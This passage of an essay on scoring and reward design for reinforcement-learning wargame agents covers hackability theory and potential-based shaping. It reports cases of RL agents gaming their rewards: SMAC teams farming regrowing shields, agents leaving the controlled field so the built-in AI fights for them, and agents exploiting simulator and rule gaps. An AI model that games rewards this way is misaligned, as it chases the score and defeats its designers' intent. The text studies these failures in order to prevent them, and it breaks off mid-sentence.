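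The list of disagreements is more useful than the coefficient. Five of the six disagreements over the Atlatl score involve game A or game B, so the designer can see that the main problem is the timing of the capture. The sixth comes from the high score for game D, in which Blue earned 192 points by driving through the city once.

Varied histories are important, because a set in which Blue always fights for the city would not have revealed that. Muslimani and colleagues recommend histories with clearly different kinds of behaviour. They produced theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards, but they also suggest human demonstrations. A military designer could adapt records of old exercises.

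The number of histories needed is less clear. In a small game about finding food and water on a 4 × 4 grid, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 histories closely followed those from 1,200. An officer could rank 12 histories in an afternoon, which would give 66 pairs. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which applied the coefficient to a racing simulator, found that the coefficient predicted success reliably only once the set of comparisons reached a certain size. The full set held 400 comparisons, far more than the 10 per round that the designers had collected in their main experiments. A combat simulation with many unit types probably resembles the racing simulator more than the grid.

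There is some evidence that the coefficient helps designers. In the grid study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent of the time with it. However, the "expert" ranking came from the game's own performance measure, so the study did not test the coefficient with experts who are unsure or inconsistent.

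A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a person's judgements instead. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The resulting agents touched down on the landing pad in 63 percent of trials when the practitioner had seen the coefficient, compared with 20 percent when they had not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Setting the weights was hard work either way. Participants changed them about 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

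### Points for ignoring the mission

Histories written by people tend to contain what people would do. To find stranger histories, the designer can check each line of the score for points that a player could earn repeatedly. In TigerClaw, crossing the wadi repeatedly earns nothing extra, at least before discounting, because a retreat cancels the points for crossing. Corbett's reward for approaching the enemy can be earned repeatedly. In Atlatl, the points for damage cannot repeat unless units can regain strength. The city points repeat in every phase, which is reasonable if Blue is defending the city but not if Blue's only unit there left long ago.

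Next, the designer should look for the highest score a player can get while ignoring the mission. It helps to ask someone who enjoys winning games and hasn't been told about the relief column. In game C, Blue never goes near the city and still scores 32, slightly more than in the successful game B. In game D, Blue also ignores the mission and scores even higher. Every acceptable success ought to score above anything a player can reach without attempting the mission.

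Final-state scoring does better here, but it can still score a failure to take the city above a capture. Suppose each side has five units. If Blue destroys four Red units without loss but the fifth remains in the city undamaged, Blue scores −240 + 400 = +160. If Blue captures the city, inflicting 100 points of damage and losing 200, it scores only 240 + 100 − 200 = +140.

The designer can calculate how large the city's value, V, must be to prevent this. Blue's lowest score when it holds the city is V − 450, which it gets if it has lost 450 points, has one unit left with a strength of 50, and has done no damage to Red. Blue's highest score when Red holds the city is 450 − V, which it gets if those losses are reversed. Every game that ends with Blue in the city therefore scores above every game that ends with Red in it only if V is greater than 450.

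At that point value, however, an agent gains by taking the city even if it loses four of its five units. If the commander also needs a force that can fight the next day, no single point value for the city will express this. The designer could instead award the points only if Blue has the city *and* at least three fit units. This condition matches the order more closely than a sum does, but it gives a near miss the same score as a disaster, so an agent would have little to learn from until it succeeded.

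### Sanity checks from self-driving cars

Researchers on self-driving cars have met the same problems, and some of their checks also apply to combat. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications and proposed eight sanity checks. It treats failing any of the first four as a fault in the reward and failing any of the other four as a warning. The table adapts the checks to combat and applies them to Atlatl's score, assuming the commander needs the city at the end.

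| Fault to look for | Question about a combat score | Atlatl's score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Does it pay for a way of fighting rather than a result? | Partly: holding the city early is a means to having it later |
| Wrong order of preference | Does a game that every commander would call worse score higher? | Yes: game A beats game B |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | At what odds does a costly attack pay, and would the commander accept them? | The odds depend on how many phases are left |
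| Learnable loophole | Does bad behaviour earn more than the same game without it? | Yes: a unit can pass through a city and keep earning |
| Missing attribute | Which outcomes cost nothing? | Supply and civilian harm, among others |
| Redundant attribute | Does one event earn points under two headings? | No: damage and destruction together add up to 100 |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designer adjust the weights until an agent looked good? | The formula cannot answer this |
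| Incomplete description | Are the game's length and ending part of the published score? | Black gives both for the experiments |

A simple way to test the order of preference in a driving reward is to compare the total for a car that stays parked with the total for one that drives well for half the journey and then crashes. Knox and colleagues could calculate these totals for nine rewards, and seven gave the crash the higher total. A designer of a combat score could likewise compare a unit that never leaves its position with an attack that collapses halfway.

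The other two rewards passed that test but failed the one for risk. To test risk, Knox and colleagues compare a safe course of action with a gamble that can succeed or fail, and calculate the chance of success at which both have the same expected total. Under all nine rewards, leaving the parking space was worthwhile even for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where that standard is unfair, but the rest were for ordinary driving.

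Here is the same calculation for Atlatl. Red holds the only city with k phases left, and Blue can attack with two fresh units. If the attack succeeds, Blue takes the city at once without loss and keeps it, which improves the score by 48k compared with staying put. If it fails, Blue loses both units, or 200 points. With a chance of success p, attacking pays if

p × 48k > (1 − p) × 200, that is, if p > 200 / (200 + 48k)

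With ten phases left, Blue should attack if the chance of success is above 29 percent, but with one phase left it needs 81 percent. A commander who only needs the city at the end values success as much in the last phase as in the first, so there is no reason for the required odds to rise. Final-state scoring gives 29 percent throughout. The commander can check that figure directly by saying how good the odds would have to be to justify risking two companies for this city. Most officers would probably find this easier than saying how many points a company is worth.

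Knox and colleagues discuss an objection to strict standards for risk. If the penalty for crashing is too large, a car that drives badly at first may learn to stay parked and never improve. Corbett's squad may have stayed out of the fight for the same reason. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or make the crash penalty small early in training and raise it later. In both cases the score keeps the full penalty. Any temporary reduction applies only to the training reward, so it does not affect how anyone judges the finished agent.

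They also show that a sensible-looking measure can hide a choice about which outcomes count as equal. Suppose a taxi earns points in proportion to the distance it covers. One that always stops halfway earns the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. Atlatl's city points work the same way. An agent that holds the city for half of every game earns as much as one that holds it for the whole of every second game, but only the second agent is certain to hold the city at the end of some games.

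Trial-and-error design was common in driving research. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them until the car drove acceptably. Rewards tuned this way may suit only the learning method and length of training that the designer used. Adjusting the score after watching an agent is sensible, however, when the designer learns something about the task itself. A designer who sees an agent drive through a city and leave may realise that "holding" requires a garrison, and should then add that requirement to the score.

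### Why a clean result on paper proves little

Even if a score passes every check, an agent might raise it in a way that harms the mission. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is impossible. They compare a proxy reward with a true reward. Here the proxy is the game score, and the true reward is the commander's intent, on the generous assumption that somebody could write it as a number. Let J be the average total that a policy earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

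J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

so that changing from π to π′ raises the score and makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more points than one the owner would prefer. If it earns a point only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Leaving something out of a score is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when.

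The main theorem applies when the set of policies available to the agent contains an open set, which roughly means that it contains some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small changes in the probabilities of its actions. Two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that meets the first condition has to match the intent's ranking exactly, and a proxy that gives every policy the same value is useless for training.

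The exchange rate between control and damage shows why the condition is so strict. On average, an agent's Atlatl score with one city is 24 times its net number of phases in control, plus its net damage. Suppose a commander values the same two things but counts a phase as worth only 20 points of damage. An agent that gains one more phase but loses 22 more points of strength raises its score by 2 and lowers the commander's value by 2. If the agent can adjust its behaviour slightly in any direction, some small adjustment will always raise the score and lower the commander's value unless the two rates are equal. The proof works because a policy's average total is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights.

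The assumption is natural because agents trained by reinforcement learning usually choose actions by probabilities that training can change by small amounts. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds even if the agent is restricted to policies with nearly the best proxy reward, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given situation.

The main theorem does not hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that any such list has a useful proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later stated a minor condition that their proof had assumed, and proved a result like the main theorem for errors in a simulator's model of the world. A staff choosing among only four written plans could therefore, in principle, use a score much simpler than the commander's intent and never rank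 the plans wrongly.

The ranking test also uses a finite list, so it cannot prove that a score is sound enough for training. A score can agree with the commander on all 66 pairs from a dozen histories and still go wrong on a policy that nobody listed. Even a simple wargame allows an enormous number of policies. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) describes one Atlatl scenario with about a billion distinct states, and a policy has to specify what to do in each state it might reach. The test can still show that a score is faulty, because one clear disagreement with the commander is enough.

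The theorem proves only that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it or that the harm will be large. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts even the smallest misranking, and it also counts excellent plans that score badly, which are a missed opportunity rather than a danger. A score that values a city a few points too highly may never cause trouble in practice.

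Laidlaw and colleagues' looser definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), may be closer to what a commander wants to know. A proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a reference policy. In a wargame, the reference could be a scripted agent or the staff's own plan. The designer would then ask whether the highest-scoring plan is worse than the one the commander already has. Finding the highest-scoring plan generally requires training an agent.

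## Rewarding an agent step by step during training

Designers can train an agent by rewarding it with its score when the game ends, but they usually add shaping rewards during the game. An agent may be able to collect these extra rewards without raising its score.

### Why victory alone teaches too little

Much of the evidence comes from StarCraft II, the game TigerClaw is built on. *StarCraft II* (2017), which presented the game as a test for reinforcement learning, calls win, tie or loss "the real reward that we care about". But reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they came before a better result. If an agent loses its first ten thousand games, every action has led to the same result, so the agent has no basis for preferring one over another.

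The game's built-in score changes far more often. It adds up a player's own resources, upgrades, units and buildings, so it rises when the player mines and falls when the player loses something. Destroying an enemy army adds nothing to it. The score correlates somewhat with winning, but a player can raise it for a long time by mining without fighting.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduces SMAC, a set of 14 small StarCraft battles without the game's economy. A separate agent controls each friendly unit and sees only that unit's surroundings, while the game's scripted agent plays the enemy. The aim is to win as many battles as possible by destroying every enemy unit, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

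In one of these battles, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which have to get close to attack. The Stalkers can win only by repeatedly shooting and running away for at least 100 steps. A script that had the whole team fire at the nearest enemy won 0 percent of 1,000 games, and agents moving at random are unlikely to do better. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tested another learning method on SMAC, describes learning from wins and losses alone as "prohibitively hard" in most of the battles.

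SMAC offers a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but by default it also rewards damage and kills. Samvelyan and colleagues encourage researchers to use this default so that their results are comparable.

Intermediate rewards often reflect the designer's opinion of how to fight. *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (2018) rewards damage to the enemy and subtracts damage to the agent's own units. To encourage teamwork, it also subtracts 0.5 whenever a unit moves in a direction where there are no other units. Against an equal force, this equals the penalty for losing five hit points (a unit dies when it has none left). A unit that takes ten steps over empty ground to flank the enemy would therefore receive the same penalty as for losing 50 hit points, although the result of the battle does not depend on the route.

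### StarCraft's regrowing shields

Zealots and Stalkers belong to the Protoss, a race whose units have shields as well as hit points. Attackers must deplete a unit's shield before they can reduce its hit points. Lost hit points don't grow back, but the shield slowly does once the unit has been out of combat for a while.

SMAC's default reward counted damage to both health and shields. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents that could have finished off Protoss units instead held back, let the shields recover and shot them off again, over and over. This earned the most reward but did nothing to win the battle.

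Samvelyan and colleagues published the values: one point for each point of damage, 10 for a kill and 200 for a victory. They then scaled all rewards so that a team could earn about 20 in a battle. A Zealot has 100 hit points and a shield of 50, so in the battle against five Zealots the rewards work out as follows:

| Event | Points | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting off one Zealot's shield | 50 | 1 |
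| Removing its 100 hit points | 100 | 2 |
| Bonus for killing it | 10 | 0.2 |
| Bonus for victory | 200 | 4 |
| Destroying all five once and winning | 1,000 | 20 |

Shooting off one regrown shield earns as many points as five kill bonuses. If the team has killed four Zealots and the last is nearly dead, finishing it earns 210 points for the kill and the victory, but shooting off its regrown shield five times earns 250. If all five Zealots are alive and nearly dead, finishing them earns 250 points, which the team can match by shooting off each regrown shield once. The maximum of 20 doesn't include regrown shields, so a team that earns more than 20 in this battle must have collected points for some shields more than once.

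The Stalkers also lose little by waiting, because they have to keep running from the Zealots anyway. However, the time limit restricts the number of cycles. d4marl's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* gives a limit of 150 steps for another SMAC battle, in which two Marines face a single Zealot. To make up for never winning, the Marines would have to shoot off a full shield every 30 steps. But a team that runs out of time loses only the bonuses it has not yet earned, because the default reward has no penalty for defeat.

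The same behaviour appeared in the 2021 experiments, in the battle against five Zealots. After a short time in training, the team won almost every game. Then its average reward rose quickly while its win rate fell and became unstable. This is a clear example of the score–reward gap, and a designer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

The same method produced an equally unexpected tactic in a battle of six Zealots against 24 individually weaker Zerglings. Samvelyan and colleagues had expected a good team to block a narrow passage. Instead, one or two Zealots drew most of the enemy away and died, while the others hid in a corner and later attacked from behind. This won battles, so it was consistent with both the score and the reward. A commander of real soldiers might still refuse to sacrifice them as bait, but that would be a mismatch between the commander's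 intent and the score, and changing the training reward alone would be the wrong remedy.

Dharna and colleagues report that a patch closed the shield exploit, after which agents broke the simulator itself. The problem may have remained in the code that other researchers used. The 2021 experiments came two years after SMAC's publication, and *oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, Ecosyste.ms' index of proposals for the public code, lists one titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal" that was still open after more than three years. The title suggests that the code could reward the regrowth itself, for example by counting the size of each change in enemy strength and ignoring the direction. A full cycle would then earn 100 points, 50 while the shield grew and 50 when the agent shot it off.

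*QMIX* (2018), which introduced a learning method for teams, awarded 10 points for a kill and 200 for victory. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still used the same basic values.

A large victory bonus doesn't always make winning worth more than doing damage. *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) gives up to 1 point for removing all of the enemy's starting health, up to 4 for killing all its units and 8 for winning, so damage can't earn more than victory as long as the enemy doesn't regain health. If the enemy did regain health, and a reward of this kind counted every loss but ignored every recovery, an agent that removed the enemy's full starting health nine times would earn 9 points, more than the victory bonus.

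In MAgent2, a simulator of battles between large teams, small penalties are enough to cancel the reward from repeatedly hitting an opponent and letting it recover. According to Farama's documentation, units have 10 hit points, lose 2 to each attack and recover 0.1 every turn, so players should kill opponents quickly. Each hit on an opponent earns 0.2, but by default an agent loses 0.1 for every attack and 0.005 for every turn. An agent that hits an opponent, waits 20 turns for it to recover and hits it again therefore gains 0.2 and loses 0.2 per cycle. With a lower attack penalty, the loop would produce a net gain.

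Rewards for exploration can cause the same kind of loop. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the video game Pokémon Red and was rewarded for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. The agent stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem. In simulated combat, scouts rewarded for each new sighting might similarly stay behind the front and watch a busy road.

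### Charging for what the enemy regains

A designer can stop the shield loop by rewarding damage only when it takes a unit below its lowest strength so far, but the agent then needs to know each unit's history to tell whether a shot will earn a reward. The designer can instead subtract points when the enemy regains strength. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, 1999) develops a general form of this second method, now called potential-based shaping.

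The designer first chooses a potential, Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Over a game of T steps, the discounted total of these additions is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1}))

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line. Only the two ends remain:

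γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero whenever a game ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting position and not on anything the agent does. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy under the original reward is still the best. Skalse and colleagues showed that two different rewards rarely rank all policies identically, but this construction guarantees that they do.

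Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a reward for moving between states does not have this form, adding it changes the best policy in at least one environment. The reward may still be harmless in the designer's own simulator, but the designer would have to show that separately.

For the battle with the Zealots, the potential could be the damage that the enemy currently carries, which is its starting strength minus its present strength. It is zero at the start. This is what one Zealot is worth if the team never kills it, with γ set to 1 to keep the figures simple:

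| Event | SMAC's damage reward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stalkers shoot off the shield | +50 | +50 |
| Shield regrows | 0 | −50 |
| Stalkers shoot it off again | +50 | +50 |
| Shield regrows | 0 | −50 |
| Time runs out | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +100 | 0 |

When the agent hits something, it still gets the immediate signal it needed to learn. It gains reward for the damage, then loses that reward when the shield regrows or, at the latest, when the game ends.

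With γ in the formula set to 0.99, the agent earns 49.5 points for shooting off a shield in one step. It then loses half a point for each further step the shield stays down, and 50 points when the shield regrows. If the shield came back on the very next step, discounting would reduce the 50-point loss to 49.5, and the agent would gain nothing from the loop.

Some rewards resemble this form but don't quite fit it. TigerClaw's reward gives 10 points for crossing the wadi and takes 10 for retreating. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that comes 30 steps after the crossing is worth only about 7.4 points at the time of crossing, so a unit that crosses and then goes back still gains about 2.6. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) describes a reward with the same weakness, which gives 10 points when a side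 gains the advantage and takes 10 when it loses it. Corbett's squad could gain reward by walking back and forth even without discounting, but it would gain nothing that way if its closeness to the enemy were used as a potential.

### What potential-based shaping leaves alone

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of outcomes, including any mistakes in it. If a designer adds it to Atlatl's score, a game in which Blue holds the city early and then loses it still scores higher than one in which Blue takes the city late and keeps it, so the shaping does not help the relief column. An agent may even learn sooner to pursue the wrong objective.

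The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which an agent may never find. A poorly chosen potential can mislead the agent throughout training. If the only way around a minefield leads away from the enemy, a potential that rises as the agent gets closer to the enemy will discourage every step of the detour. The best potential would be the highest expected score still available from each state. An agent that had it would need to look only one move ahead, but a designer who could calculate it would have little reason to train an agent.

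The final deduction is easy to get wrong. A team that destroys all five Zealots has received 750 points in advance, and the designer must subtract them on the last step, when the team also receives its victory bonus of 200. Because deducting 750 points at the moment of victory looks odd, a designer may be tempted to leave the deduction out. The shield loop would still earn nothing, at least before discounting, but damage would become part of the objective, so a team that inflicted 700 points of damage and then lost would keep all 700.

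### Atlatl's "Boron" reward

Atlatl's score needs no repair of this kind, because both sides' points count and damage does not heal in the scenarios described. An agent could simply receive each change in the score as it happens, and the changes would add up to the final score. Black instead trained agents on a modified version called Boron:

reward = max(0, change in score) × (remaining strength ÷ original strength), plus 25 at the end of the game

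Taking the max replaces every negative change in score with zero. This may help early in training, when an agent that loses points in every fight could learn to avoid fighting. But it also removes the half of the score that penalizes the agent for losing points.

Suppose a game has ten phases and one city, and nobody fights. Blue holds the city for five phases and Red holds it for the other five, so the game is a draw with a score of 5 × 24 − 5 × 24 = 0. If each phase's points arrive in a separate step, Blue's agent receives 5 × 24 = 120 points before the bonus for its own phases and nothing for Red's.

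Now suppose Blue holds the city for only four phases but keeps Red out for the entire game. Blue's score and reward are both 96. That score is much higher than in the game where Red held the city half the time, but the reward is lower. A force that blocks the road to the city without entering it earns no reward, although it saves Blue 24 points in each phase that Red would otherwise have held the city.

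The result depends on how the program divides time into steps. If one step covered a phase of Blue control and a phase of Red control, the two would cancel before the max had any effect. Likewise, a unit that inflicts 30 points of damage and takes 50 in return earns nothing if both happen in one step, but earns 30 (reduced slightly for lost strength) if the return damage comes in the next step. Two programmers could therefore implement the same formula with different step lengths and train agents with different preferences.

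Losses count only through the strength factor, which reduces later rewards. A Blue force of five fresh units that loses one keeps 80 percent of its strength and earns 80 percent as much from then on. If it would otherwise have held the city for 20 more phases, the loss lowers its total reward by 96 points, close to the 100 that the score deducts for a lost unit. With one phase left, the loss lowers the reward by only about 5 points. The agent therefore has little reason to preserve units near the end, when a last-turn rush is already tempting.

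Black's 25-point bonus is meant to discourage such rushes, but the formula as printed awards it whatever state the force is in. If games have a fixed length, they all receive the bonus at the same time, so it cannot make one ending better than another. If games can end early, discounting makes the bonus slightly more valuable in shorter games, which does not discourage a rush.

Multiplying the bonus by the remaining strength would at least make it depend on losses. Losing one of five fresh units would then reduce the bonus by 5 points, still much less than the 24 points for holding the city in the final phase. The bonus would have to be several times larger to remove the incentive to sacrifice a unit for the city.

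These faults may have made Black's agents worse, but they did not inflate the results, because Black judged the finished agents by the game score.

### The discount factor as a weight

The discount factor multiplies every later reward, so it weights rewards by when they arrive. Designers usually treat it as a technical setting and leave it out when they discuss what an agent should value. The table shows how much of a reward's value to the agent remains when the reward is a given number of steps away.

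| Discount factor | 20 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead | 200 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.0007 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Suppose an attack loses Blue 100 points at once and gains 240 points 20 steps later, improving the score by 140. With a discount factor of 0.93, the later gain is worth only 56 points to the agent, so it does not attack. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain is worth 196 points, so the agent attacks.

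Discounting can also make an agent reckless. A raid that earns 30 points now but leads to the loss of a 100-point unit 20 steps later lowers the score by 70. With a discount factor of 0.93, the agent counts that loss as only 23 points, so it goes ahead with the raid. A commander would probably call the first agent timid and this one careless, but discounting causes both behaviors, and no change to the points for cities and units would reveal that.

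Each step is a decision, and the number of steps may have little to do with how much time passes in the battle. A Blue force of ten units can make 200 moves in a 40-phase Atlatl game. If each move counts as a step and the discount factor is 0.93, the 240 points that final-state scoring gives for holding the city at the end are worth about 0.0001 points at the start. A force with one unit would make only 20 moves in the same game, and the city would be worth 56 points at the start. The end of the game would therefore count far less for the larger force because it has more units to move.

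Whether shield farming is worthwhile also depends on the discount factor, which Samvelyan and colleagues set to 0.99. Suppose five Zealots are nearly dead, and ignore the time spent shooting. Finishing them now earns 250 points. Waiting for all five shields to regrow, shooting them off and then finishing the Zealots earns 500, which is worth the delay if the shields take fewer than 69 steps to regrow. If only one Zealot is left, the choice is between 210 points now and 260 later, and waiting is worthwhile only if the shield regrows within 21 steps. The team therefore has more to gain by waiting if it leaves all the Zealots alive.

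A discount factor of 0.93 would reduce the limit for five Zealots from 69 steps to about 10, and might well stop the farming. But the Stalkers need at least 100 steps to win, and the 200 points for a victory 100 steps away would be worth only 0.14, so the agent would have little incentive to win either.

A designer can avoid the problem by setting the discount factor to 1, which is mathematically sound if every game has a limited length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers commonly do this when they train language models, whose answers also have a limited length. This makes the signal noisier, because the agent has to relate each decision to everything that happens afterwards. If the designer does discount, it makes sense to repeat the earlier ranking test with discounted totals, since the agent will try to raise those. Potential-based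 shaping does not help, because it preserves the best policy for whichever discount factor the designer has chosen.

### Learning from shaped rewards without keeping them

Shaped rewards can also guide an agent's early experience while the agent learns only from the real result. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) tests this approach in microRTS, a simplified strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight.

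Their method trains a main agent alongside an auxiliary agent. The auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward and soon picks up useful habits such as attacking. The main agent gets only the sparse reward, which in the full game is just the result of the match. Early in training, the main agent often carries out the auxiliary agent's choices, so it wins matches it would hardly ever win by itself. It then relies on those choices less and less.

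In SMAC, an auxiliary agent might still learn to farm shields. The main agent would copy some of this at first, but it would earn nothing for a regrown shield and would have no reason to continue once it had learned to win. The shaped reward influences what the main agent sees, but only the match result determines what it ends up trying to achieve. The designer has more freedom than with potential-based shaping because the hints can take any form, but the guarantee is weaker. If the auxiliary agent's habits never lead to a win, the main agent still has nothing to learn from.

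Huang and Ontañón report that the main agent learned to pursue the sparse reward and still learned about as efficiently as with shaping. In the full game, it learned to defeat an opponent that moved at random, using match results as its only reward. Such an opponent is very weak, and they left stronger ones to future work. Against a competent opponent, victories would be rarer, and the auxiliary agent would have to be much better for its guidance to produce any.

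## Loopholes in the simulator and its rules

The StarCraft battles in which agents farmed shields also produced a failure unrelated to the reward. Jakob Foerster, who worked on SMAC, told Dharna and colleagues about experiments without reward shaping, in which the team earned reward only by winning. The reward rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they found the units running out of the "field of control", the area in which the agents commanded them. StarCraft II's built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting, controlled the units outside that area.

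The agents' objective was to win battles, and leaving the field so that the built-in AI stepped in was one way to do that. The researchers had assumed that the learning agents would do the fighting themselves, but nothing in the software required it. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. A large enough penalty for leaving the field might also have worked. If a win earns 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, a team that raises its chance of winning from zero to 50 percent by leaving gains 1 point on average, so a penalty of less than 1 point would not have stopped it.

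The trick was also much easier to find than good tactics, because agents moving at random can easily wander off the field but hardly ever win a difficult SMAC battle. When reward climbs in a task that should be very hard to learn, it is worth watching a few games to see whether the agents are exploiting a loophole.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case from the shooting game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs at the player. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from shooting and could put out fireballs that had begun to form. It scored well, but moving this way doesn't stop monsters or fireballs in the real Doom, so a policy that relies on it fails there.

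### Restoring the missing constraint

Ha and Schmidhuber could test their agent in the real game. Designers of combat simulators can't test a plan in a real war, but they can add the missing constraint to the simulator and see whether the move still works.

Soldiers in Corbett's simulator cannot enter buildings. In the village assault, a trained agent might beat the staff's plan by 60 points under this rule. If its lead falls to 5 points when the designer lets the defenders go indoors and runs both plans again, most of its advantage came from the loophole. If the lead stays near 60, the agent found something about the village that the staff had missed.

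The designer should first run the trained agent unchanged in the repaired simulator. The agent may do badly just because the simulator looks unfamiliar, even if its tactic was good. The designer should therefore also train a new agent there, or write a script that carries out the same tactic, and see whether the tactic still works.

The kind of constraint that is missing also matters. No commander can waive the laws of physics, so a plan that breaks them is worthless. But people choose safety rules and rules of engagement, and might choose differently in another situation. A plan that breaks one of these rules may work perfectly well and still be forbidden.

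### Eurisko's fleets

In the summer of 1981, a computer program designed the winning fleet in a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame. Players spent an imaginary budget of one trillion credits on warships, weighing about fifty factors for each ship (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). Douglas Lenat of Stanford University gave his program, Eurisko, descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, such as acceleration and armour. Eurisko then fought about 10,000 simulated battles, changing its fleet after each one. Lenat, who had never played Traveller, encouraged the program's better ideas and weeded out its mistakes, and he estimated his own share of the credit at 60 percent.

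Most players brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko brought 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first battle it lost 50 ships in four rounds, but its opponent lost 19 and had only one left. Eurisko also had in reserve a tiny unarmed ship so agile that Lenat called it "literally unhittable by any reasonable enemy ship". The program had found the idea in a simulated battle, when a lifeboat survived for many rounds after the rest of its fleet was gone.

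Some of this was probably just good design. The runner-up in 1981, a human player, apparently drew much the same conclusion from the same rules. According to *Hobby Pages* (2025), a wargaming blog, that player also entered many small, heavily armoured ships, though without Eurisko's specialised ones, and could have beaten all the conventional fleets too.

The rules did have gaps. In the draft *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982), who organised tournament games, calls missiles the greatest problem. They weighed nothing and launchers never ran out of them, and some games went on for more than 400 turns. Housman proposed giving each launcher in a turret ten missiles, enough for ten turns. Eurisko's first battle lasted four rounds, so this limit would not have changed it even if all the fleet's small weapons had been missile launchers.

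Housman wanted a roll of 12 always to hit a fighter, whatever its advantages. Two dice show a 12 once in 36 rolls, so if the rule had also covered lifeboats, an enemy firing 36 shots a round would have hit one about once a round. As another remedy, a commenter on the draft suggested declaring a player beaten as soon as none of that player's ships in the battle could fire, so that an unarmed ship could no longer prevent defeat, however hard it was to hit.

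Housman also proposed deciding games by the share of its original cost that each fleet had lost. Eurisko would still have won that first battle under this rule if all the ships in a fleet cost the same, because it lost about 52 percent of its fleet and its opponent lost 95 percent. A real admiral might have been less satisfied, because another victory like that would leave hardly any ships for a third battle. Eurisko had no reason to save ships, because each tournament battle stood alone.

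The draft does not show which changes the organisers adopted. Lenat told Johnson that they changed the rules significantly for 1982 and announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Eurisko had learned design principles general enough to work under the new rules, and it won again. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if it entered and won in 1983, so Lenat withdrew it. *Hobby Pages* describes the 1982 fleet as numerous again but fast and unarmoured, nearly the opposite of the first, although its author could not find the list of ships. Without that list, it is hard to tell whether Eurisko had found new gaps in the rules or had designed another good fleet.

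### AlphaDogfight

Simulated fighter combat, unlike simulated spaceship combat, can be compared with real battles. In August 2020 the US military's advanced research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16s at close range. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how an agent from Heron Systems, a Maryland company, came first among eight teams and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, five fights to none.

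Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, whose agent came second, explain the rules of the simulator. The aim was to reduce the opponent's health to zero within 300 seconds. The aircraft did not fire bullets. Instead, an opponent lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone in front of the attacker's nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet, at a rate of

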